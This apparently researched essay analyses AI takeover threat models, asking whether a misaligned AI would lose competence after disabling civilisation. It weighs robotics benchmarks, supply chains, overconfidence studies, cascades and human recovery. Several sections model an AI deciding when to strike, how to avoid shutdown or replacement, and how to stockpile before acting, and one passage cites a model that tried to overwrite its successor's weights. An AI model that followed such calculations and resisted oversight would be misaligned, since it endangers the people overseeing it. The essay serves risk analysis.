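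General-purpose language models can control robots too. Anthropic found that they mostly failed when driving a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when supervising a controller that could already move the robot. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models in a simulated contest beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at handling objects. One recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until somebody told it to use the handles.

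Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that resembles the aftermath in one respect, because the model has to learn to use an unfamiliar body from very little practice. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The testers then scored it on ten scenes per task with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

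The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra fitted a part onto a cart arriving on a conveyor in every attempt. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack. No model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. None of the ten tasks involved repairing anything.

AI is getting better at controlling real robots quickly, but from a low base. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, using about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. In the aftermath, money would no longer matter, but the computing power would have to come from the AI's shrinking supply. Playground also found that the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed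 older one had doubled about every five weeks since September, compared with every five months over the previous two years. If the recent pace lasted another year, the best system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes each. At the older pace, it would complete about a quarter.

Most of the recent jump came from new language models, which supports Cotra's view that brains have been the main bottleneck. The results provide much less evidence about Lee's other concerns. A robot can score very well on a benchmark and still have an elbow motor that wears out in a week, and testing a simulated robot doesn't show whether a million real ones could be manufactured.

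### Starting from existing industry

Yudkowsky and Soares have a different reply to the problem of supply chains. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they argue that a superintelligence could rely on human infrastructure for as long as necessary and use it to build its own. For example, existing robots could build better robot factories until the AI no longer needed people. They point out that humans started naked on the savannah and still built a technological civilisation, and that a superintelligence would be much smarter and would start with our industry.

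This largely answers Heninger's objection if the AI becomes self-sufficient before it strikes. It also shows that the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario of sudden death need not have overlooked its need for power. It is much less help to an AI that strikes before then, because the machines might survive the attack but the trade that supplied them with parts, fuel and skilled workers might not.

The comparison with early humans also leaves out that their bodies healed, ran on wild food and reproduced without factories, so they could take as long as they needed. An AI on today's hardware would start with far more knowledge and equipment, but it would have to build replacement chips before too many of its existing ones failed.

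Robots may not be the only way to do that. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. An AI built on such technology might not need chip factories or humanoid robots. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it might take decades. He compares it to flight, where engineers can build airliners but are nowhere near building an artificial bird that is as energy-efficient as a real one and can land on a branch. An AI that had not finished this research before a drastic act would have to continue it with whatever laboratories, electricity and helpers remained.

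## Whether a capable system would foresee the loss and hold back

An AI would not need to be superintelligent to foresee that a cooling pump would be hard to replace once the suppliers have gone. Heninger pointed out in a 2023 post that an AI could doom itself in this way, and the post may well be in the training data of a model trained on internet text. Premise 5 is that the system nevertheless fails to foresee the loss and either prepare for it or hold back.

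By this argument, an AI would not disable civilisation and then find itself helpless. An AI that wasn't capable enough to think about spare parts probably couldn't disable civilisation either, since that would take a lot of planning. An AI that could do it would presumably think about spare parts, and would then have better options than striking at once. It could wait, stockpile and practise, or pursue its goal in a way that kept the power stations staffed.

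The dilemma works only if an AI that can do the damage can also foresee the aftermath. It might not be able to, because the two abilities draw on different knowledge. Planning a drastic act requires predicting a working civilisation, about which the AI has vast amounts of data, while foreseeing the aftermath requires predicting a world it has never observed. But the AI can expect trouble in that world without predicting the details, just as someone who moves to a country without speaking the language knows that many conversations will go wrong but can't say which.

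### Attempting a takeover and succeeding

In a discussion with forum commenters, titotal argued that an AI needs far more intelligence and rationality to subjugate everyone than to escape and attack humanity. As a result, titotal expects huge numbers of AI versions to be able to attempt a takeover but not complete one. titotal also argued that nobody will fix the geopolitical judgement of an AI designed to make paperclips.

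One commenter replied that AI might cross the gap quickly, as Go programs went from beating some good players to being clearly better than the best in a few months. titotal answered that AI learns this fast in games, where it can play against itself, or where it has huge amounts of machine-readable data. Self-driving cars have taken much longer because they have to cope with freak events, and titotal thinks taking over the world would be more like driving. Freak events seem an even bigger problem in the aftermath, when most of what happens would be unlike anything in the AI's training.

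titotal said that an AI in a robot body couldn't do a backflip at the first attempt, however many manuals it had read. In another reply, a commenter agreed but thought the AI would realise this and avoid plans that needed a backflip, or learn to do one first. titotal responded that any long plan involving many unpredictable people contains some "backflip steps", for which the AI has too little data and has to take a chance.

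This response better explains why an AI would fail than why it would try. An AI that knows its plan contains unavoidable gambles can decline to start. As another participant in the discussion pointed out, a patient AI could delay the risky steps until it had improved, so its decision depends heavily on how much time it thinks it has.

For the argument about the aftermath, titotal's threshold for success also needs to be split in two, because an AI might be able to disable civilisation but not to get by afterwards. Self-limitation requires that such an AI either doesn't realise it couldn't get by or has a reason to act anyway.

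### Acting now or waiting

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a forum post, suggests that an AI might attack earlier, and with less chance of success, than people usually imagine, because further training might change its goal or its developers might abandon it for a better model. Either would be a disaster from the AI's point of view.

Suppose an AI is choosing between acting today and acting in three years. At either date, its drastic act has a 0.5 chance of working. If it acts today, it has a 0.1 chance of coping with the aftermath well enough to reach its goal. Three years of preparation would raise that to 0.8. Let $s$ be the chance, each year, that the AI stays in place with its goal intact. All these numbers are invented. The AI's overall chances of reaching its goal are

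$$\text{now: } 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05 \qquad \text{in three years: } s^3 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4\,s^3$$

The two are equal when $s^3 = 0.125$, which means $s = 0.5$.

| Yearly chance of staying in place | Acting now | Waiting three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The break-even point is 0.5 because raising the AI's chance of coping from 0.1 to 0.8 in three years means doubling it every year. In general, waiting another year is worthwhile if that chance grows by a factor of more than $1/s$. If $s = 0.9$, the chance needs to grow by only about 11% to justify another year. But if a fourth year of preparation would raise it only from 0.8 to 0.85, the AI should act after the third.

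GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within about two months, so a yearly survival chance below 0.5 is plausible. An AI that cared only about its own version would have little time before it was replaced, and a successor would not make up for the loss. An AI that cared about some result in the world might not mind being replaced by a successor with the same goal. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers this possibility but calls it unlikely if each misaligned AI's goal is more or less a random draw from a wide range.

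Rivals, like the prospect of replacement, can give an AI a reason to act early. titotal has argued that if competing AIs multiply faster than an AI's own chances improve, its odds are best today, however bad they are. A weak AI that improves slowly would then have more reason to strike at once than a strong one.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a related choice. At each step, people shut the agent down with probability $p$. The agent can prevent this by confronting them, which reduces its total reward by $C$ but lets it keep collecting its normal reward $r$ at each step. If $r = 1$, $p = 0.1$ and the risk of shutdown comes after each reward, an agent that never confronts people can expect a total of about 6.5 over ten steps. An agent that confronts them at the start gets $10 - C$, so confrontation is the better choice if $C$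 is below about 3.5.

Premises 1 to 4 contradict the assumption that the reward stays the same afterwards. If the agent could collect only half its normal reward in the aftermath, confrontation would yield $5 - C$, and the agent would do better to risk shutdown even if $C$ were zero.

Real systems may not weigh their options this carefully. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* expected the least capable systems that could take over to vary, with some striking early and others waiting whether or not it was sensible. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be fairly rational. Someone replied that this might hold for the system's general picture of the world, but doubted that it would reason equally well about its own values and future selves.

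### Getting something without a drastic act

The calculation leaves out the option of never acting. Suppose an AI could get a tenth of what it wants by peaceful means. If full success counts as 1, that outcome is worth 0.1, twice as much as acting today. The AI would then hold back even if it were certain that its developers would replace it tomorrow, as long as it could get that tenth first.

A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggested that an AI could pursue its goals peacefully by trading with people, asking for legal rights, or writing arguments for its values that might outlast it. Redwood Research proposes that developers offer deals to misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over. Under such a deal, an AI might reveal its misalignment and help make later systems safe in return for a donation to a foundation that represents its interests. The main obstacle is that the AI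 may not believe people will keep their word. Redwood Research takes this point from the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents sometimes fight because neither can commit to a settlement.

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, compares an AI's choice to that of an employee who is thinking of stealing $10 million from her company. She has to consider how likely she is to succeed, how much she minds lying and stealing, what would happen if she got caught, and how happy she is in her job. She would also have to spend the money on the run, under a false identity, and Carlsmith argues that she should judge what it would be worth to her in those circumstances.

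An AI that wants power may have little use for it in a ruined world. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith gives the example of a peaceful, flourishing kingdom that you could take over only by "nuking it to smithereens". You might want to rule the kingdom but have no use for the wasteland. Similarly, an AI that wants as much computing capacity as possible has a reason to preserve chip factories and their staff. But foreseeing the loss might deter it only from drastic action, and lead it to attempt a quieter takeover instead.

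### Goals that make the aftermath irrelevant

An AI has no reason to hold back for fear of losing its competence if its goals don't depend on what happens after the collapse. Suppose an AI wants only to minimise carbon emissions over the next month. A collapse would achieve that goal, and the AI would lose nothing it cared about if its chips stopped a week later. Nor would losing its competence limit what it achieved, because it would already have succeeded.

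Carlsmith notes that seeking power is useful only if an AI has time to gain power and use it. Most short-term goals therefore give an AI less reason to attempt a takeover. An AI that has to finish a piece of code in ten minutes has no time to seize a data centre first. But an AI with a short-term goal also has no reason to avoid being helpless next year. The dangerous cases are the few in which the destruction itself serves the goal, or in which the AI gains something immediately and ignores what follows.

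An AI's indifference to its own survival has a similar effect only if the AI has no long-term goals. Heninger noted that an AI with such goals would have to keep running to pursue them.

### How well models predict their own success

An AI with long-term goals could still act too soon if it misjudged its chances. In the earlier example with $s = 0.9$, waiting was almost six times better than acting. But if the AI thought its chance of coping without preparation was 0.6 instead of 0.1, it would expect 0.30 from acting now and 0.29 from waiting, so it would act. A fair amount of evidence now exists on whether language models make this kind of mistake.

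In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model's estimates were too high on average, although most models' estimates predicted somewhat better than chance which tasks they would fail.

The researchers then offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model had a 50% chance of being able to complete each contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, so the poor decisions came mostly from poor estimates.

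Sonnet 3.5 remained overconfident, but it was averse to risk, and a fairly small fall in confidence made it decline many more contracts. This is some support for deterrence, since an AI that greatly underestimates the difficulty of the aftermath might still hold back. However, the model had several low-stakes failures to learn from, while an AI deciding whether to cause a collapse would have no such practice.

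Models' forecasts didn't generally improve as they worked through a long task. In a third experiment, models repaired software using up to 70 tool calls and gave a new forecast after each one. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder software tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. They asked separate copies of the model that did the work for estimates before, during and after it. The copies couldn't run tests.

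| | Actual success rate | Estimate after reviewing the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Before the work began, Gemini's average estimate was 99%. An AI that gives itself a 99% chance of coping whether or not it prepares will see no benefit in preparing, so this is the most dangerous form of overconfidence when an AI is deciding whether to act or wait.

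The models became less confident as they worked through a task. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Even well-founded doubts would be of little use halfway through a drastic act, when the damage might already be irreversible.

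Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates of whether a task had succeeded by asking the reviewing model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. When asked whether the work was correct, the models gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the failed tasks. When asked to look for bugs, they did so for 45%. GPT's confidence fell about equally for good and bad work. Claude and Gemini seemed to get better at telling the two apart, though the sample was too small to be sure. An AI could easily ask itself what would go wrong in the aftermath of a disruption, and even a general drop in confidence might be enough to make it hold back.

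Training can also reduce overconfidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step its chance of eventually completing a task. If its stated chance is $c$, and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, part of its reward is

$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

Under this scoring rule, an agent gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.3, an agent that states 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while one that states 0.9 scores 0.43. In a simulated household, training reduced the calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at its tasks.

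Predicting failure is less impressive when the agent does it late in a task. In recorded runs from two of three environments, a formula using only the number of steps taken and the length of the agent's output predicted the outcome at least as well as the trained agent. Hathidara therefore also tested the confidence agents stated at the first step. The agent trained in the live environment could recognise from the start which tasks it tended to fail, but found it harder to tell which attempts at the same task would succeed. For an AI considering a drastic act, recognising that a task is too hard is the more useful ability.

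Salesforce AI Research's *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a different method, in which a simple separate model estimates confidence from the pattern of an agent's entire run. The model's estimates were consistently better than those of strong alternatives on eight benchmarks.

Hathidara's agent learned from the known outcomes of 2,880 attempts in live training, spread over 120 rounds of 24. An AI has no record of previous aftermaths to learn from, so it could only carry over a general habit of caution from tasks it had failed elsewhere. None of these experiments tests whether such a habit survives a change as large as a collapse.

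The models in these experiments are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how overconfident today's systems are. But self-knowledge does not necessarily improve with other abilities. Barkan and colleagues found that it improved from one Claude model to the next on short tasks, but found no such trend among GPT or Llama models.

### One misjudgement among many systems

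Even if nearly all AI systems would hold back, one that misjudged its prospects could be enough to disrupt civilisation. Suppose 1,000 systems are each capable of a drastic act, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of badly overestimating how well it would cope afterwards. If their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes this mistake. The systems that act will tend to be the most overconfident, for the same reason that the best-looking of 1,000 plans is usually overrated.

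In practice the errors would probably not be independent. In 87% of cases in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Shared errors make it more likely that many systems go wrong together, rather than just one in a thousand. They also mean an AI can't rely on a second opinion from another model.

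If there are many systems, failures that spread between them might also cause a collapse that none of them chose. Foresight could not deter any system in that case, because none would have faced the decision.

### Which systems would hold back

Whether deterrence or self-limitation is more plausible depends on the system's goal, its self-knowledge and how secure its position is.

| Kind of system | What it would probably do | Reading |
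|---|---|---|
| Long-term goal, sound self-knowledge, secure position | Wait and prepare, or work within civilisation | Deterrence, possibly temporary |
| Long-term goal, sound self-knowledge, about to lose its position with no good alternative | Act despite poor odds | Self-limitation |
| Long-term goal, overconfident about the aftermath | Act too early | Self-limitation |
| Goal that the act itself achieves | Act | Neither |

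The system about to lose its position is a problem for the dilemma, because it foresees its likely failure and acts anyway. It neither prepares nor holds back, so Premise 5 is still true of it. Better foresight alone would therefore not rule out self-limitation.

Deterrence is more plausible for a highly capable system with long-term goals and time to spare. To hold back, such a system needs only a general suspicion that the aftermath would go badly, which it could get from reading about other collapses or asking what might go wrong. Self-limitation is more plausible for a less capable or more hurried system, which can do enormous damage before it is able to judge its own limits or wait. Such a system is believable because, in the experiments, models from 2025 and early 2026 could already do difficult work but greatly overestimated their chances of finishing it.

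How long deterrence lasts depends on why the system is holding back. If it lacks spare parts and practice, each year of preparation gives it less reason to wait, and it has almost none once it is self-sufficient. If it is holding back because a working civilisation meets many of its goals, it might never have a reason to act.

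## Which kinds of catastrophe become more or less likely

The harm from a drastic act depends on whether the AI still works afterwards and whether people can rebuild. The argument about lost competence is about the AI, but that loss would also affect what happens to people.

| | People can recover | People cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI stays competent** | A long contest between survivors and a working AI | Lasting takeover or extinction |
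| **The AI loses its competence** | A disaster, then rebuilding | Ruin with no winner |

Sienicki and Sienicki count it as recovery if people keep or regain the capacity for a viable future, even without today's institutions or technology.

If the whole argument holds, a strike ends in the bottom row. If only premise 5 fails, the AI may not strike, and then none of the four outcomes occurs. If the argument fails completely because AI can learn to cope within days, strikes end in the top row. The argument could also hold only for unprepared systems, in which case only AIs that strike before preparing would break down.

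An AI can stop survivors from rebuilding only while it still works, so its failure could greatly improve their chances of recovery. Suppose those chances are 90% if the AI fails and 30% if it stays competent. With even odds that the AI fails, their overall chance is 60%. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a permanent loss can also happen during a catastrophe, and then a later breakdown of the AI would come too late.

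### A strike that nobody wins

A sudden strike by a system that then fails requires all five premises. If the self-limitation reading is right, more sudden strikes end in ruin and fewer in an AI victory, but the total number of strikes doesn't rise.

Writers on AI risk may have neglected this kind of disaster. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), observes that most takeover stories feature an extremely capable AI because they assume fairly competent human defenders. The post concludes that an AI slightly above human level could still defeat humanity if civilisation responds badly to new threats.

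One commenter thought that killing everyone would be much less likely without a rapidly self-improving AI. That leaves many possible disasters big enough to stop chip factories or research labs but small enough to leave survivors. In the commenter's example, bots become good at hacking but not at maintaining secure code. Without planning any drastic act, they fill the internet with scams and faulty software until people go back to paper. Chip production and large-scale AI development, which the bots depend on, mostly stop.

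### Whether people could rebuild

In a 2020 study of whether the collapse of civilisation would soon lead to human extinction, Luisa Rodriguez considered three catastrophes of increasing severity.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
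| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She expects leftover food and goods to keep some people alive for one to ten years, which gives them time to learn to farm. Survivors would also live in many separate groups, and humanity needs only some of them to last. If 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is

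$$0.99^{800} \approx 0.0003$$

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%.

Rodriguez warns that the calculation is too optimistic if the groups' fates are linked. A drought affects one region, but a competent and hostile AI could pursue every group. If it had a 20% chance of killing them all, the risk of extinction would be at least 20%, however many groups there were. Her estimates therefore apply better to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

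People would face unfamiliar conditions too. Most city dwellers' skills are at least as closely fitted to a working civilisation as the freight AI's, and Rodriguez discusses the same stranded explorers whose deaths support premise 1. She replies that one to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers. Even if half of humanity died, she thinks more than 50 million people would very likely have the skills and resources to feed themselves. A collapse would change a subsistence farmer's work much less than an office worker's. An AI that runs as thousands of copies of one model lacks this variety, so every copy has the same gaps in its knowledge.

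Rebuilding industry is harder to predict, because industrialisation has begun only once. Rodriguez examined a pessimistic case, in which survivors' descendants lose farming as well as industry, in a 2019–20 draft titled *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* Her best guess was that the conditions for an industrial revolution take about 10,000 years to arise, and her pessimistic figure was 90,000. She expected leftover books, tools and machines to speed this up 3 to 90 times. That gives 100 to 3,700 years on the best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one.

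Rodriguez put the odds of eventual recovery at 97–99.99%. The odds are this high because she assumed in the calculation that only natural extinction could prevent recovery, and set that risk at 1 in 870,000 a year. Even over 33,000 years, the risk adds up to only a few per cent. She published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She had come to think permanent stagnation was more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

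*Civilisation resilience*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a somewhat lower estimate by Rodriguez of about 90–97% for a nuclear disaster that kills 90–99.99% of people. In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, the researcher Haydn Belfield said his own book chapter found that extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely. *Update on civilizational collapse research* also concludes that most collapses would be temporary.

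How much survives a collapse may matter more than how quickly people start again. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible civilisations over 1,000 years. One, a fragmented and deregulated society, starts with 700 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year, so it collapses after about 467 years unless a random shock comes sooner. It then lies dormant for 70 years and restarts with 10% of its original resources, which last 47 years. If it restarted with 35%, they would last 163 years.

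Across the scenarios, this recovery fraction and the rate at which a civilisation uses up resources influenced the results most. But Blanco and colleagues chose most of the values by judgement, and their model restarts every civilisation after a delay, so it can illustrate what would help a recovery without showing that one would happen.

None of this research is about a collapse caused by AI, in which automation could make recovery harder. Rodriguez thinks rebuilding would be much harder once the people who ran the old systems have died. If AI systems had been running the power stations for twenty years, there would be few such people even on the first day of the collapse. The same automation would help the AI keep its electricity on. Over time, automation could therefore move the likely result of a strike from the bottom left of the table towards the top right.

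### Waiting until machines can do the work

If premises 1 to 4 are true today and an AI foresees the problem, it has a reason to delay its takeover until machines can replace human labour, when premise 4 would no longer hold. This makes an early takeover less likely and a delayed one more likely.

Ajeya Cotra says in her discussion with Timothy B. Lee that AI systems seem to need self-sufficiency to drive humanity fully extinct. That is true if the systems want to go on existing. But if causing extinction would itself achieve an AI's goal, the AI has no need to wait until it is self-sufficient, as the previous section explained.

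The delay could be long or short. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when self-sufficient AI will arrive, and an AI with a modest goal could act long before then.

### An AI with a human workforce

An AI without robots could also direct people to do physical work. Premise 4 would then fail, because the workers would supply the labour and some of the know-how that the AI lacks. Under premise 2, though, those workers would still be hard to predict.

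If an AI would still need human workers after disrupting civilisation, it is more likely to keep some people under its control than to kill everyone. An AI that knows it needs workers has a reason to limit the damage and to keep certain towns fed and supplied. This lowers the risk of human extinction but raises the risk of lasting subjection.

A misaligned AI might not have to force people to help it, but helpers it recruited before the strike could be less loyal afterwards than it expected. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* suggests that people would eagerly help such an AI because they found it exciting, ideologically attractive or profitable. They might be less eager once money had lost its value and their relatives were hungry.

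Lee says that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could manage with humanoid robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. Human workers would therefore matter most while the AI needed far more workers than it had robots. During that period they would have some power over it, because they could stop work.

### Change slow enough for AI to keep up

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of civilisation without an attack, a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any coordinated plan. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems have also always needed people's labour and thought, and they suspect this need matters more.

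In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Those wages fund much of the consumer spending that guides what companies produce. Similarly, a government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and take some notice of what they want.

If AI does the work instead, these reasons weaken. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money to influence laws and public opinion. People might remain prosperous but have less and less say. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

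This process doesn't depend on any of the five premises. If conditions drift by 1% a month and an AI retrains every month, it is never more than about 1% out of date, even if the world is unrecognisable after twenty years. People may fall behind, however. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and expect AI to produce subtler versions of such problems much faster.

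The first half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a similar decline, in which AI gets very good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure. Police systems, for example, might reduce complaints and make people feel safer by hiding information about their own failures. People would sense that something was wrong but might never reach a consensus about it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection to gradual scenarios. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the resistance and conflict that could halt or reverse the trend. He compares the expectation of advanced AI to a rumour that a bank will fail, which can ruin a sound bank because customers act on it. Likewise, people who expect powerful AI might cause a social upheaval before it arrives.

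Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. Christiano similarly thinks that some states may slow down sharply and then fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but a weaker one that they would win. If he is right about upheaval, though, the change would no longer be gradual. AI systems would suddenly face people behaving in new ways, and premise 2 would become relevant again.

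The argument about the aftermath leaves this danger roughly as likely as before. The danger may increase slightly, because an AI that holds back from a drastic act stays in use, and society depends on it more every year.

### When lost competence is the cause

In the cases so far, a catastrophe might cause an AI to lose its competence. The second half of *What failure looks like* describes the reverse, in which failing automated systems push others outside the conditions they were trained on, and this loss of competence causes the catastrophe.

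A simple model shows how sensitive such a cascade can be. Let $R$ be the average number of further systems that each failing system causes to fail. If $R$ is below 1, then $n$ initial failures lead to a total of about

$$\frac{n}{1-R}$$

Suppose each system supplies ten others, and each of those has an 8% chance of failing when its supplier does. Then $R = 0.8$, and ten initial failures lead to about 50 in all. If the systems are slightly more brittle, so that the chance is 12%, $R$ is 1.2 and failures tend to multiply until few systems are left to fail or somebody intervenes.

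A cascade can happen only if premises 1 to 3 are true of many systems and those systems adapt too slowly to stop the failures from spreading. It doesn't require premise 5, because no system has to decide on anything. Evidence that AI copes badly with unfamiliar conditions therefore suggests that a takeover is less likely but a cascade is more likely. Someone who finds premises 1 to 3 reassuring about a takeover should also be more reluctant to let AI run the electricity grid.

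AI could also adapt too slowly to keep working during a collapse but quickly enough to recover in the aftermath. For example, a system might need two days to adjust to new conditions, when the collapse spreads in an hour and the aftermath lasts a year. This would make sense of Christiano's account, in which automation collapses but leaves powerful influence-seeking systems behind. Those systems could fail along with everything else and then recover sooner than people do.

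Christiano sees those surviving systems as the main difference between this scenario and an ordinary accident or war. If premise 4 is also true of them, they don't recover, and the result is a severe industrial disaster with no AI in charge. People would still have to repair the damage. Christiano doubts that people could withstand such a failure unless they had already made a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on machines that might break.

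*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* connects cascades with gradual decline by describing how smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. In the simple model, this corresponds to $R$ rising slowly for years with no visible effect until it passes 1.

### Whether a failed attempt would be a warning

If premises 1 to 4 are true of early systems, their attempts at takeover will often fail. For example, if one attempt in ten would succeed, there is a 73% chance that the first three all fail. A failed attempt would be a useful warning only if it failed before the aftermath and did less damage, because an AI that fails in the aftermath has already disabled much of civilisation.

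Christiano thinks such warnings may never come. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before a failure they can't recover from.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts that warnings will be unclear and argues that there are already plenty for anyone who knows where to look. Its examples include an OpenAI model that lied, schemed and tried to overwrite its successor's weights. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* expects people to ignore or play down early warnings, even deaths, because someone will recast concern as alarmism or a threat to a company's reputation. One commenter on that post is more hopeful that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful.

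People could also draw the wrong lesson from a failed takeover. If an AI seized several data centres and then lost them because it couldn't maintain the cooling, some observers would conclude that AI takeovers don't work, when the failure would show only that this AI was unprepared. The failure would also warn people, but later AIs would probably read about it in their training data and learn to stockpile spare parts for the cooling. Each well-publicised failure would make Premise 5 less likely to hold.

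### What to watch

A few trends would show whether AI's dependence on people is shrinking. Cotra wants to know how much physical work is already automated in power production and at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. If her timeline is right, machines should take over more of this work within the next few years. She would also track the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoid robots that factories produce. If nobody could build an excellent hand even for $100 million, that would suggest a technical obstacle and not just a lack of demand.

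Lee would pay more attention to what robots cost and how easily people can repair them. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if engineers redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. He regards humanoid robots as an early warning sign. If robotics advances quickly but companies build very few humanoids, people probably still have an essential role alongside specialised machines.

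These trends all concern how long an AI could last without people, but how long people could last without AI deserves as much attention. A power company could test this by having its staff run a station for a week with the AI switched off. If fewer stations passed the test each year, the risks of a cascade and of an unrecoverable collapse would both be growing, even if robots weren't improving.

Cascades are also more likely when many essential services use the same few models. If a hospital, a bank and a water company all rely on one model, a single unfamiliar situation could make all three fail at once.

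### Safer, or only later?

The reassuring view is that AI's dependence on civilisation gives researchers years to find and correct misaligned systems, because a capable AI has a reason to leave people alive and industry running for now. An AI that attacks anyway may break down before it can stop survivors from rebuilding. On this view, the most extreme outcome, in which an AI soon kills everyone and carries on alone, is much less likely than stories of sudden takeover suggest.

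The opposing view is that the same dependence only postpones the danger and makes an eventual takeover more likely to last. Suppose that any strike by a misaligned AI causes mass harm, and that there is a 30% chance that such an AI exists and will eventually strike. As in the earlier example of acting or waiting, the AI has a 10% chance of coping with the aftermath if it strikes now and an 80% chance if it prepares first.

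| | Chance of mass harm | Chance of lasting takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The AI strikes now | 30% | 3% |
| It waits, and people don't find it | 30% | 24% |
| It waits, and people have a 60% chance of finding it first | 12% | About 10% |

In the last case, the delay cuts the chance of mass harm by more than half but roughly triples the chance of a lasting takeover. People would need an 87.5% chance of finding the AI in time to keep the risk of takeover at 3%. Whether the delay helps therefore depends on how people use it and on how much worse one considers a permanent takeover than a catastrophe from which humanity recovers.

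The table assumes that a waiting AI will strike unless people find it. The reassuring view is stronger if the AI is content to work within civilisation and never strikes. People could still gradually lose their influence or suffer a cascade of failures, since neither requires a strike.
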